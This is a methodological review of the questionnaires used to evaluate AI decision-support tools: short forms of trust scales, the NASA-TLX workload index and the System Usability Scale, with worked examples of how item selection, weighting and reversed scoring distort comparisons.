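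The measure of intentions is the weaker part of this evidence. All four studies used written scenarios, and none recorded behaviour. Participants read a story, then rated their agreement with statements that they could trust the assistant and, after that, that they would follow its recommendation. These statements are so close in meaning that a strong relation between the answers was nearly guaranteed. With the S-TIAS included, the regressions explained 85% of the variance in intentions in Study 3 and 88% in Study 4, far more than attitudes usually explain of behaviour. McGrath and colleagues had also used the correlation with intentions to select the items, which gave the S-TIAS an advantage on this test, although the participants were new. They call for further studies with actual behaviour and a broader set of uses.

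### Why three similar questions look so reliable

The S-TIAS had an alpha of 0.97 in both studies, compared with 0.95 for the full scale. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three typical TIAS items should reach only 0.83, and it would take about 20 of them to reach 0.97. An alpha of 0.97 from three items implies an average correlation of

0.97 / (3 − 2 × 0.97) = 0.97 / 1.06 ≈ 0.92

This is partly because half the participants read about a good assistant and half about a bad one, which moved the answers to all three items up or down together. In Study 3, the version of the story accounted for about half of the variance in S-TIAS scores. Assuming the same amount of random error, alpha among people who had read the same version would be roughly 0.94, with an average correlation between items of about 0.84. A study comparing two similar versions of a competent tool should produce figures closer to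 these.

A correlation of 0.84 is still very high, and the obvious reason is that the three statements mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. Someone who says they can trust an assistant will usually also say that they are confident in it and that it is reliable. People may also notice the similarity and repeat their previous answer to be consistent. If they misjudged the first statement, the repeated error raises alpha as if it were reliable measurement.

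Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, tried to measure this effect using 37 psychology students' answers to a three-item scale on competitive motivation, with items such as "It is important for me to do better than other students". Alkhadim used software to rate how similar the items were in meaning, then adjusted the correlations for that similarity. Alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.79. The adjustment is rough, since it removes what a pair of items shares with the third item but not the overlap within the pair. The sample was also tiny, so the result illustrates the direction of the effect better than its size. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, a guide for researchers in medical education, notes that a very high alpha may be a sign of redundant items and mentions a recommended maximum of 0.90.

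 By the limit that *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* cites, the S-TIAS has one or two questions too many.

Choosing items to raise alpha can also remove important content from a scale. Alpha treats everything an item doesn't share with the others as error, even when the difference is real. For example, people might find an assistant reliable but doubt its integrity, which lowers the correlation between the two items. A researcher who drops the integrity item to raise alpha no longer measures those doubts. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, call this the attenuation paradox. Selecting items for high correlations makes a scale more consistent but narrows it to one part of the construct, so they recommend keeping some items with moderate correlations. Their example is a test of health knowledge, which is a much broader construct than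 most people's attitude to one tool, so the problem may be milder for trust.

The S-TIAS kept no item on integrity and none of the five distrust items. That is unsurprising, since three of the four selection statistics favoured items that resembled the rest of the scale. McGrath and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that performance matters most when users judge whether to trust AI. They also point out that the S-TIAS still detected the dishonest assistant in Study 4. But the user in that story ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary, so the assistant had also performed badly. A stricter test would describe an assistant that recommends the best plan but hides the commission it earns.

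Even when the S-TIAS detects a problem, it can't identify the cause. The incompetent assistant scored 2.66 and the dishonest one 2.92. A developer would need to improve the first assistant's recommendations and disclose the second's sponsorship, but the scores don't show which fix is needed. The full TIAS has items on deception and integrity that a researcher can examine separately. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that trust and distrust may be one construct or two, but a form with only favourable statements can't measure distrust. The S-TIAS also has no protection against people who agree with everything. Someone who answers 7 to every item scores 4.5 on the TIAS and the maximum of 7 on the S-TIAS.

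*Trust in automated systems as a multidimensional psychological construct* (Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of how much a general short form leaves out. The TrustSix questionnaire it presents has 30 items, five for each of six dimensions: global trust, integrity, unbiasedness, perceived performance, vigilance and transparency. The five global items also serve as the short form. In a sample of 883 people who rated fictional systems, such as one for detecting skin cancer, 97% to 98% of the variance in the overall score was systematic, but a single general trust factor accounted for only 75% to 80%. The remaining fifth or so came from the more specific dimensions, and a short form on general trust misses it however reliable the form is. The proportion could differ for the TIAS, which has fewer items and covers other topics.

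### TAIGHA-S: four questions about a piece of health advice

Kopka and colleagues took more care to preserve content when they shortened TAIGHA, their scale for AI health advice, to the four-item TAIGHA-S. They had started by defining trust as being willing to follow the advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as avoiding it because one expects harm. Each had a cognitive side (what people expect to happen) and an affective side (how they feel about relying on the advice).

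A program called AI-GENIE cut GPT-4.1's 60 candidate statements to 28. It converted each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, removed near-duplicates and dropped statements that did not group consistently. The remaining statements split perfectly into a trust group and a distrust group, but Kopka and colleagues then dropped 18 of them because fewer than nine of the ten expert reviewers had rated them as relevant. Sorting statements by similarity of meaning evidently doesn't establish that they belong in the scale. Thirty lay readers then checked the wording of the ten final statements, and at least 28 found each one clear.

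In the main study, the patient descriptions came from a set of 27 and the advice from OpenAI's o3 model. Kopka and colleagues used the 385 participants' answers both to test the full scale and to choose the short form, which has one cognitive and one affective item for each score:

| Score | Cognitive item | Affective item |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions" | "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" |
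| Distrust | "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks" | "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account" |

Within each category, they chose the item that correlated best with the rest of its subscale and used factor loadings to break ties. The cognitive distrust item was the only one in its category, because the other four distrust items are all about unease or distress. Without the rule of one item per category, the short form could easily have lost its only question about health risks.

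The short form has an alpha of 0.88 for trust and 0.84 for distrust, almost exactly what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for cutting five items to two (0.86 and 0.84). Both values are below the 0.97 of the S-TIAS. Alpha did not rise as it did for the S-TIAS, partly because the items in the full scale were already so alike that selecting among them could raise it only a little.

Kopka and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between the short and full versions of each subscale. This figure is inflated because the two short-form items are also in the full subscale and participants answered them only once, so the same answers, including their errors, enter both scores. If five items correlate at 0.75 on average, the mean of two typical items will correlate at about 0.96 with the mean of all five. The correlation would be nearer 0.90 if people had answered the two forms on separate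 occasions, with independent errors. No one in this study answered the four questions without the rest of the scale, whereas McGrath and colleagues tested their short form separately.

Unlike the S-TIAS studies, this one recorded participants' choices. The table shows how each score correlated with switching to the AI's recommendation among the 146 participants whose first choice differed from it.

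| Score | Correlation with switching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| TAIGHA distrust | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| TIAS | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General tendency to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |
| TAIGHA-S trust | 0.35 | Not reported |
| TAIGHA-S distrust | −0.14 | Not reported |

The short trust score predicted switching as well as the long one. For the short distrust score, the interval from a sample of 146 is roughly −0.30 to 0.02, which includes zero. Two questions on distrust may therefore be too few to predict switching, or distrust may have little to do with switching.

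Kopka and colleagues conclude that their scale is more strongly associated with reliance than a general trust scale is, but the evidence is weak. The intervals for TAIGHA trust and the TIAS overlap over most of their length. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference, because the same people answered both questionnaires, but a test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. (The test uses the correlation between the two scales in the full sample, 0.67.) The comparison also favours TAIGHA because it sets a score for trust alone against a TIAS score that mixes trust with distrust, and distrust was the weaker predictor.

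Participants answered the questionnaires after making their final choice. Some may have reported more trust because they had just followed the advice, so the correlation doesn't show that trust came first. Switching also doesn't mean that someone chose well, because the AI can be wrong. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, similarly says that a high or low trust score on the S-TIAS cannot by itself establish good judgement.

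Even so, the correlation of 0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the variance in switching, is a useful check on the regressions on intentions. Part of the difference between the two results arises because a yes-or-no outcome limits how high a correlation can go, but much of it probably reflects the gap between saying one would follow advice and actually following it.

### The case for a single question

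If the three S-TIAS items correlate at 0.92, a single item has a reliability of about 0.92, and adding the other two raises it by only 0.05. The high alpha that seems to justify the S-TIAS is therefore also a reason to ask only one question.

In *Normalizing the Use of Single-Item Measures*, Matthews, Pineault and Hong (2022) argue more broadly for measuring a construct with one question. A single question takes less time, which reduces fatigue and the number of people who drop out or tick the same answer all the way down the page. Researchers who feel obliged to have several items may also add ones that are only loosely related to the construct, or ask the same thing repeatedly.

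Matthews and colleagues wrote single items for 91 constructs from research on work and organisations. Each item restated the construct's definition or gave examples from it. For instance, the item for commitment to an employer was "I felt emotionally attached to my organization". They then ran five studies:

1. Working adults judged how well each item matched its definition. The match was strong or very strong for 71% of the items.
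2. Other working adults reported whether they had trouble understanding or answering the items. Most items caused little or none.
3. People answered the same items again after a day, two weeks or a month, and the researchers correlated the two sets of answers.
4. The researchers compared the items with longer scales and with outcomes the items should predict.
5. Experts rated how broad each construct was, to test the common view that single items suit only narrow constructs. Breadth was unrelated to how well the items had done.

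Across the first four studies, 75 of the 91 items showed what the researchers call very good or extensive validity. This is strong evidence against rejecting single items on principle, but weaker evidence for a single item on trust in AI, because Matthews and colleagues excluded constructs that had inconsistent definitions or no valid longer scale. Trust in AI might not have qualified, since it has several competing definitions and its most popular scale went two decades with little validation. Matthews and colleagues also advise against single items when a construct's definition has several dimensions or when different groups may interpret the question differently. A clinician and a software engineer could easily mean different things by "I trust this system".

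Reliability is harder to check with one question. Alpha needs at least two items, so researchers have to ask the same question again later and compare the answers. For the item on commitment, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.73 after a day and 0.69 after a month. For one on abusive supervisors, the correlations were only 0.47 and 0.54. With trust in a tool, a low correlation could mean either that the question is unreliable or that trust has changed, as it should when people see the tool make mistakes.

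Low reliability also hides real relations. If researchers record the behaviour without error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose trust has a true correlation of 0.40 with following advice. A single typical TIAS item, with a reliability of 0.61, would show a correlation of 0.31, while the S-TIAS, with a reliability of 0.97, would show 0.39. A study using the single item would need nearly 60% more participants than one using the S-TIAS to detect the relation equally well. But a single item with a reliability of 0.92 would show a correlation of 0.38, a negligible loss. In this example, the quality of the remaining question therefore matters more than whether there is one question or three, although 0.92 is probably too high for the same reasons that the alpha of the S-TIAS is.

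Asking the same question repeatedly can make the average answer more reliable. If people answer one question after each of 30 decisions, and the item has a reliability of 0.61, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of their 30 answers a reliability of about 0.98. This assumes that each person's trust stays stable and that errors are independent from one decision to the next. If trust changes during the session, which is often the reason for asking repeatedly, researchers need the individual answers, and averaging does not make those less noisy.

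*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (Nesset, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) compared one question with two validated questionnaires in a COVID-19 triage scenario, as part of research on trust between humans and robots. All three were similarly sensitive to changes in trust. The researchers limit this conclusion to situations with distinct breaks in trust, where almost any reasonable question should detect a drop. Neither this study nor those behind the S-TIAS and TAIGHA-S tested the harder case of detecting a small difference between two tools that both work well.

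## How is workload measured, and what is lost when the NASA-TLX is trimmed?

Each of the six NASA-TLX questions covers a different source of workload, so dropping one changes what the score covers as well as its precision. The three S-TIAS items mean nearly the same thing, so dropping one of those would change little.

*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) drew on 16 experiments in which people rated ten workload-related factors. The tasks ranged from simple mental and manual exercises to aircraft simulations. The finished questionnaire has six ratings, each on a line with 20 equal steps that researchers score from 0 to 100. The table lists the six ratings with invented answers for one person.

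| Rating | What the person rates | Ends of the scale | Example rating | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering | Very low to very high | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | Very low to very high | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How hurried the pace was | Very low to very high | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | Success at the task | Perfect to failure | 40 | 2 |
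| Effort | Work needed to perform that well | Very low to very high | 70 | 4 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | Very low to very high | 50 | 1 |

The performance scale runs from perfect to failure so that a higher number means more load, as it does on the other five scales. The 40 in the example therefore means the person felt fairly successful. Anyone who expects a high mark to mean a good result can easily answer this question backwards.

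The weights come from a separate step. The person sees all 15 possible pairs of the six sources and picks the source in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. A source's weight is the number of times the person picked it, so the weights add up to 15.

weighted score = (5×80 + 0×10 + 3×60 + 2×40 + 4×70 + 1×50) / 15 = 990 / 15 = 66

Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain mean, known as the raw TLX:

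raw score = (80 + 10 + 60 + 40 + 70 + 50) / 6 = 310 / 6 ≈ 51.7

The weighted score is 14 points higher because this person gave the most weight to the sources with the highest ratings. Physical demand has a weight of 0, so it doesn't count.

That zero weight comes from the weighting method. *Weight watchers*, a critique of the procedure, points out that the paired comparisons offer no direct way to call two sources equally important. Anyone who chooses consistently must give the six sources weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. The top source then counts for a third of the score and the bottom source for none of it, even if the person thinks all six matter about equally.

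The argument for weights is that people mean different things by workload. According to NASA's guide to the computer version, the combined scores vary much less from person to person than ratings on a single workload scale do. This supports asking several questions instead of one, but it doesn't show that weighted scores are better than a plain mean. According to MeasuringU, a usability research firm, removing the weights made the score more sensitive in some studies, less sensitive in others, and no different in the rest. These mixed results make it hard to justify the 15 extra judgements that weighting requires.

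### How trimming breaks comparisons

If a researcher drops physical and temporal demand, the same person scores

(80 + 40 + 70 + 50) / 4 = 60

Dropping physical demand alone also gives 60. The four ratings in the NeuroViz survey, which left out physical demand and performance, would give 65. A reader who compared a trimmed 60 from one study with a raw 51.7 from another would conclude that the first tool was more demanding, even though the answers behind the two scores could be identical.

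Trimming does less harm within a single study if the dropped rating is about the same for every tool. It then shifts all the scores and enlarges the differences between them, but does not change their order. If the dropped rating differs between tools, the order can change. Suppose a second tool is rated 70 for mental demand and 90 for temporal demand, compared with 80 and 60 for the first tool, and the other ratings are the same. The second tool's raw score is 55 and the first tool's is 51.7, so the second is more demanding. Without physical and temporal demand, the second tool scores 57.5 and the first scores 60, so the second appears less demanding.

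### What recent studies changed

Researchers testing AI tools in 2025 and 2026 have changed both the set of NASA-TLX ratings and the answer format. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) kept four ratings in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, which compares ways to check AI answers. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used five to test whether a chatbot saves effort on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) also used five in their study of prompts that make people question an AI's plan before they accept its draft.

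Two other studies kept all six NASA-TLX subscales. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), people adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker with the help of AI recommendations. In *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* (Szabó, Visuri and colleagues, 2026), people found their way around a campus building with directions from a robot, a smartwatch or both.

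| Study | Ratings left out | Answer format | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Physical, temporal | Slider, 0 to 20 | Brevity; not relevant to the task |
| Yu and colleagues | Physical | 7 points | None given with the method |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Physical | 5 points | Not applicable to the task |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | None | 7 points, reported as 0 to 100 | |
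| Szabó and colleagues | None; each analysed separately | 7 points in the method section, 10 in the printed questionnaire | |

Leaving out physical demand is reasonable for desk work, though doing so still changes the overall score. Participants in the study by Chakraborty and colleagues rated the physical demand of moving sliders on a screen at about 22 out of 100, both with explanations (22.5) and without them (22.1), so dropping the item would have had little effect on that comparison.

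Temporal demand is harder to dismiss. Irons and colleagues asked, among other things, whether their tools save time, and they recorded how long each judgement took. But the dropped rating would have measured how hurried people felt, which recorded time doesn't capture. That feeling can vary even when nobody sees a clock. Yu and colleagues used a hidden timer, and people working with the chatbot still felt less hurried than people working alone, by 0.36 points on the seven-point scale.

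Differences in answer format also make the scores harder to compare. A mean m on a scale from a to b converts to the original 0-to-100 range as 100 × (m − a) / (b − a). The NeuroViz workload score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 17, and a score of 9.5 on the 0-to-20 slider becomes 47.5. The converted scores share a unit, but they still average different ratings with different labels. For the scores from Szabó and colleagues, a reader can't be sure which endpoints to use in the formula, although the spread of the published answers fits a ten-point scale better than a seven-point one.

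The most serious change is to the direction of the performance rating. In the egg study, the answers ran from "very low" to "very high", and a high answer to a question about success naturally means that things went well. The mean performance rating rose from 37.4 without explanations to 54.4 with them. The paper treats this as an improvement, which fits the rise in the share of perfectly cooked eggs from 29% to 54%. But the published averages show that the rating was included in the raw score without being reversed, so feeling more successful counted as more load.

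| Raw score | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 44.8 | 44.1 | −0.7 |
| With performance reversed | 49.0 | 42.6 | −6.4 |

Chakraborty and colleagues found no significant change in the overall score and concluded that explanations don't add to workload. That conclusion still holds after the correction, but the correction reveals a drop of 6.4 points that is not visible in the published score and may be a real reduction. Testing whether the drop is statistically significant would require the individual answers. Yu and colleagues did reverse the rating, and Szabó and colleagues avoided the problem by not averaging the six ratings.

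### One workload, or a sum of six?

Nearly half of the corrected drop in the egg study, 2.8 of the 6.4 points, comes from people feeling more successful. Researchers disagree about what the average stands for, which determines whether feeling successful belongs in a workload score.

In what measurement theorists call the reflective view, a single underlying workload causes all six ratings. The ratings should then correlate, and dropping one loses some reliability but doesn't change what the score means. In the formative view, the six ratings together define workload, as rent, food and transport together define the cost of living. They need not correlate, since a task can be mentally exhausting without any physical demand.

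Cronbach's alpha means little on the formative view. If the six ratings correlate at 0.20 on average, alpha is 1.2 / 2 = 0.60, which looks poor even if every rating is accurate. Dropping the rating that correlates least with the rest would raise alpha but also remove a real source of load. Repeating the questions after an identical task would be a better check on random error.

The original weighting procedure better fits the formative view, in which the ratings together define workload. A person who gives physical demand a weight of 0 has in effect defined workload without it, and there would be little reason to allow this if the ratings were interchangeable signs of one quantity. The early documentation is inconclusive. Expert reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) credit the 1986 source with a test of validity, but found no test of the factor structure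 and no reliability figure.

In *A Deeper Look at the NASA TLX and Where It Falls Short* (2018), McKendrick and Cherry question on psychometric grounds whether the single NASA-TLX score estimates one underlying workload. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (2023), Bolton and colleagues argue that the ratings are not the kind of numbers that researchers can meaningfully weight and add.

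If ratings only put levels of demand in order, comparing tasks by their average ratings depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose one task gets 80 for mental demand and 20 for frustration, while another gets 50 for both, so that both average 50. A researcher could replace the 80 with 90 or 70 and preserve the order of the mental demand ratings. Using 90 would raise the first task's average to 55 and make it the more demanding task, while using 70 would lower its average to 45 and make it the less demanding one.

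Defenders of the scale can point to Hart, who reviewed 550 studies in 2006 and judged that it had been reliably sensitive to the differences experimenters cared about. Recent results are consistent with this, even for trimmed versions. Yu and colleagues wrote an easier and a harder version of each of 12 tasks, and the harder version always got the higher workload score. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, a short warm-up task scored lower than each of the four longer tasks that followed.

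This is good evidence that the score responds to difficulty, but weak evidence that it measures one quantity, because a rating of mental demand alone would probably have passed the same tests.

The dispute over weights matters most when the ratings disagree. When Yu and colleagues assigned people to work with or without the chatbot, all five average ratings showed less load with it, so no choice of weights could reverse the result. If a tool lowered mental demand but raised frustration, the overall result would depend on the weights, and the separate ratings would be more informative than their average. Researchers who collect all six ratings can report them separately with almost no extra work.

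### When the tool does the thinking

A low workload score for a decision-support tool can mean that the tool removed needless work, or that the person using it stopped checking its advice. Users are supposed to check the advice, and checking takes effort. For a pilot in a simulator, a lower score is usually better, because the danger is having too much to do.

In a study by Irons and colleagues, 162 participants each judged 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong by design. One group could check the answers against the full article, another had three retrieved passages, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

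| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, 0 to 20 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last row follows from the two above it. People are correct when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, so acceptance minus accuracy equals the wrong answers they accepted minus the wrong answers they rejected. With 30% of the answers wrong,

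share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) / 0.60

The passages and the explanations did equally well on workload, and both did clearly better than the full article. But people with explanations saved effort partly by checking less, and they accepted about three times as many of the wrong answers as people with passages.

The performance rating makes this worse. People who miss an error have no reason to feel unsuccessful. In this study, confidence averaged 4.2 out of 5 in both groups. If people who miss errors rate their performance as near perfect, their mistakes lower the workload score and make the tool look better.

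Low effort can also be harmless. The people whom Yu and colleagues assigned to use the chatbot reported a load of 1.74 on the seven-point scale, against 2.36 for people working alone. Wrong and poor answers, which the researchers discarded, were also less common with the chatbot (2.3%) than without it (4.7%), so the lower load didn't come with worse work.

The chatbot didn't clearly save time either. The tasks took 86 seconds on average with it and 94 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and on the easier versions the chatbot added ten seconds. Mental demand and effort fell most, by about 0.95 points each. People spent much of their time writing prompts, which they apparently found less taxing than doing the task. Expectations may also explain part of the drop in reported workload, since people who only imagined the tasks predicted an even larger drop.

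The result changed when people could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who used it reported slightly more load than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99), perhaps because they turned to it for the tasks they found hard. A survey that compares users of a tool with non-users could therefore make the tool appear to add to workload even when it reduces it.

An unchanged workload score is no easier to interpret than a changed one. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group was asked what assumptions a step in the plan relied on, a second was asked what would happen if a crucial step failed, a third got both prompts, and a control group got neither. Average workload didn't differ significantly between the four groups, but the group asked about assumptions missed fewer planted errors than the group asked about failure.

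However, a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks reversed which group was more accurate, so the study doesn't establish which prompt works better. In both analyses, how well people judged the AI's work differed between the two prompts, but the workload score did not reflect this difference.

Workload scores for decision-support tools are hard to interpret without a count of the errors people caught. Counting them requires tasks with known answers, including some that the tool gets wrong.

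### Other ways to measure effort

Researchers who only want to know how hard a task felt can ask directly. Chakraborty and colleagues asked one seven-point question about difficulty after every egg and saved the NASA-TLX for the end of each block of three. A single question needs no weights and has no subscales to drop or average in the wrong direction. However, it doesn't show where the load came from, and according to NASA, such ratings vary more between people.

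A single rating can also measure the load of just the feature being tested. Ghosh and colleagues asked people to rate the load of the whole task and, separately, how mentally demanding the added prompt was. People rated the prompt about assumptions as less demanding than the two prompts together, but the average for the whole task didn't show this difference. Reviewing a long draft takes so much effort that a brief extra question may barely affect the rating for the whole task.

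Other methods don't rely on self-reports. In a secondary-task test, participants work with the tool and press a key whenever they hear a tone. Slow responses suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare. The test can reveal a hard moment that participants have forgotten by the end, but the tones may disrupt the decisions that researchers want to observe.

Physiological measures such as pupil size, heart rate and brain activity can track effort continuously without adding a task. They need equipment, and they need controlled conditions because light also affects pupil size, and movement and stress also affect heart rate.

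None of these methods resolves the ambiguity of a low score. A doctor who accepts a recommendation without examining it will respond quickly to the tones and may show few physical signs of effort, just like a doctor whose tool has made a careful check easy. Records of what people opened come closer to measuring scrutiny, but people can open information without questioning it. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people had opened too little of the supporting information, so the people in the explanation group had opened nearly all of their explanations. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

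## What does the System Usability Scale add, and what can it not show?

A clumsy interface can discourage people from using a tool that gives good advice, and neither trust scores nor workload scores can show that the interface is the cause. The SUS questions are mainly about the interface. John Brooke developed the scale in 1986 at the computer maker Digital Equipment, where customers tried out office software for 20 minutes to an hour without any help. Brooke (1995) explains in *SUS* that these users could be very frustrated by the end, and that few would have finished a questionnaire with more than 25 questions.

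### Ten statements and one score

Brooke started with 50 candidate statements. Twenty colleagues, from secretaries to systems programmers, used them to rate two programs, one very easy to use and the other almost impossible. He kept ten that drew the most extreme answers. The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so that respondents have to read each one before answering.

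Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5. An odd item contributes its answer minus 1, and an even item contributes 5 minus its answer, so each item adds between 0 and 4 points. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100:

SUS = 2.5 × [(x₁ − 1) + (5 − x₂) + (x₃ − 1) + … + (5 − x₁₀)]

Someone who answers 4 to every odd item and 2 to every even item earns 3 points on each of the 10 items, so the score is 2.5 × 30 = 75.

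The table shortens the ten statements and gives the average answers to expect for a product with a total score of 68. Lewis and Sauro (2018) calculated these averages in *Item Benchmarks for the System Usability Scale* from 11,855 questionnaires completed in 166 industrial studies.

| Item | Statement, shortened | Average answer at a SUS of 68 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would like to use it frequently | 3.39 | 2.39 |
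| 2 | Unnecessarily complex | 2.44 | 2.56 |
| 3 | Easy to use | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| 4 | Would need technical support | 1.85 | 3.15 |
| 5 | Functions are well integrated | 3.55 | 2.55 |
| 6 | Too much inconsistency | 2.20 | 2.80 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it quickly | 3.71 | 2.71 |
| 8 | Very cumbersome | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 9 | Felt very confident using it | 3.72 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Needed to learn a lot first | 2.09 | 2.91 |

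Like the TIAS, the SUS became popular before much evidence supported it. The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) notes that the original paper reported no test of reliability, validity or factor structure. Later research filled much of this gap. According to Lewis and Sauro, studies have consistently found its reliability to be at or just above 0.90. They also report that its scores differ between products, and between people who complete their tasks and people who fail.

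### Where the benchmark of 68 comes from

The average System Usability Scale score was 68 across almost 500 studies with over 5,000 users, which Jeff Sauro analysed in *SUStisfied?* (2011), an article in the magazine of UXPA, a professional association for usability specialists. The products included business software, websites and mobile phones. A score of 68 therefore means that people found a product about as usable as the average of these products. Scores are not percentages, and a score of 70 is higher than those of only about 56% of the products.

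Whether a score of 68 is good depends on the grading scheme. Sauro and Lewis graded on a curve, using 241 industrial studies, and put 68 in the middle of the C range. An older scheme by Bangor and colleagues gives a D to anything from 60 to 69. Average scores also vary between kinds of product, so a tool for specialists may need a different standard. Repeat visitors to websites gave scores 11% higher than first-time visitors, so a new decision-support tool can score lower than an old one partly because people already know the old one.

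The benchmark applies to the full scale. A researcher who keeps three items can stretch their total to the 0-to-100 range by multiplying it by 100/12, but the result depends on which three they keep. For a product with a full score of exactly 68, the points in the table give

items 1, 2 and 5: (2.39 + 2.56 + 2.55) × 100/12 = 62.5

items 4, 6 and 10: (3.15 + 2.80 + 2.91) × 100/12 = 73.8

On the curved scale, the same product would get a D with the first set and a B− with the second. Items 3, 7 and 9 happen to give 67.5, but a researcher can't know that a chosen set will match without data like these. Three items are also less reliable than the full scale. If its reliability is 0.90, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.73 for three typical items.

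Dropping a single item is much safer. Lewis and Sauro found that every nine-item version came within one point of the full score on average if researchers multiplied the total by 100/36 instead of 2.5.

### What the alternating wording does

In 2009, Lewis and Sauro reported that items 4 and 10 of the SUS measured learnability and the other eight measured usability. Later studies failed to reproduce this split. Lewis and Sauro then tested it again on 9,156 questionnaires in *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* (2017) and withdrew their advice to report separate scores.

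| Model | CFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.799 | 0.190 |
| Usability and learnability | 0.838 | 0.173 |
| Positive and negative items | 0.958 | 0.088 |

The positively and negatively worded items of the System Usability Scale group separately. Lewis and Sauro considered this split uninteresting and recommended a single score. Scharowski and colleagues found a similar split in the TIAS but recommended two scores, because they had a theory that treats distrust as separate from trust. Nobody has proposed a comparable theory in which finding a system cumbersome is a separate attitude from finding it easy.

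The negative items also cause mistakes. A respondent who likes a tool may keep ticking 4 even when the wording turns negative. If the person in the earlier example did this on all five even items, the score would fall from 75 to 50. The score would also fall to 50 if the person answered correctly but the researcher forgot to reverse the even items. MeasuringU found this scoring error in three of 27 SUS datasets. The error is easy to miss because 50 is a plausible score.

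To test whether alternating positive and negative statements is worthwhile, Sauro and Lewis wrote a version with only positive statements and gave 213 people one of the two versions after they had used a website. Average scores didn't differ significantly between versions, and neither did the number of agreeing or extreme answers. Cronbach's alpha was 0.92 for the original and 0.96 for the positive version. With about 106 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of several points, but it gives little reason to worry about using the positive version.

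The original does offer some protection. Someone who answers 4 to everything gets 50 on it and 75 on the positive version.

### A two-item alternative

Researchers who have no room for ten items can use the UMUX-Lite, which has two: "This system's capabilities meet my requirements" and "This system is easy to use". In *UMUX-LITE* (2013), Lewis, Utesch and Maher reported reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.83 in two surveys and a correlation of 0.81 with the SUS. Correcting for random error in both questionnaires raises this correlation to about 0.94, so the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing.

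With seven-point answers, the score is

UMUX-Lite = 100 × (x₁ + x₂ − 2) / 12

Answers of 6 and 5 give 75. An earlier formula adjusted the result to match SUS scores more closely, but MeasuringU now prefers this simple conversion, especially for products that people find more usable than average.

The UMUX-Lite is a better choice than three SUS items picked for one study because researchers have already compared its two questions with the full SUS. However, its first item asks whether the tool does what the user needs. For a decision-support tool, that could include giving good advice, so the score may reflect the quality of the advice as well as the interface.

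### Usability, trust or self-confidence?

Several SUS items resemble questions that other questionnaires use to measure something else.

| SUS item | Similar question elsewhere | What that question measures |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Felt very confident using it | "I am confident in the system" (TIAS) | Trust |
| 6. Too much inconsistency | Predictable, consistent (Muir) | Trust |
| 1. Would like to use it frequently | Would follow its recommendations (McGrath and colleagues) | Intention to rely on it |
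| 8. Very cumbersome | Effort, frustration (NASA-TLX) | Workload |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | Able to understand why things happened (Körber) | Perceived interpretability |

The resemblance matters more for AI tools than for the office software Brooke had in mind. If a language model gives different answers to the same question, a user may agree that there is "too much inconsistency" even if the screens are well organized. If a good tool is meant for rare cases, an expert may also not want to use it frequently.

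Item 9, "I felt very confident using the system", can be read in at least three ways. A doctor who agrees with it may know which buttons to press (usability), feel capable of making the decision (self-confidence) or believe the tool's output (trust). The evaluation of *CardioAI* (2025), a system that helps clinicians watch for heart damage from cancer treatment, treated the item as a measure of clinicians' confidence in their ability to use the system. Lewis and Sauro likewise suggest using it to measure how confident people feel with a product.

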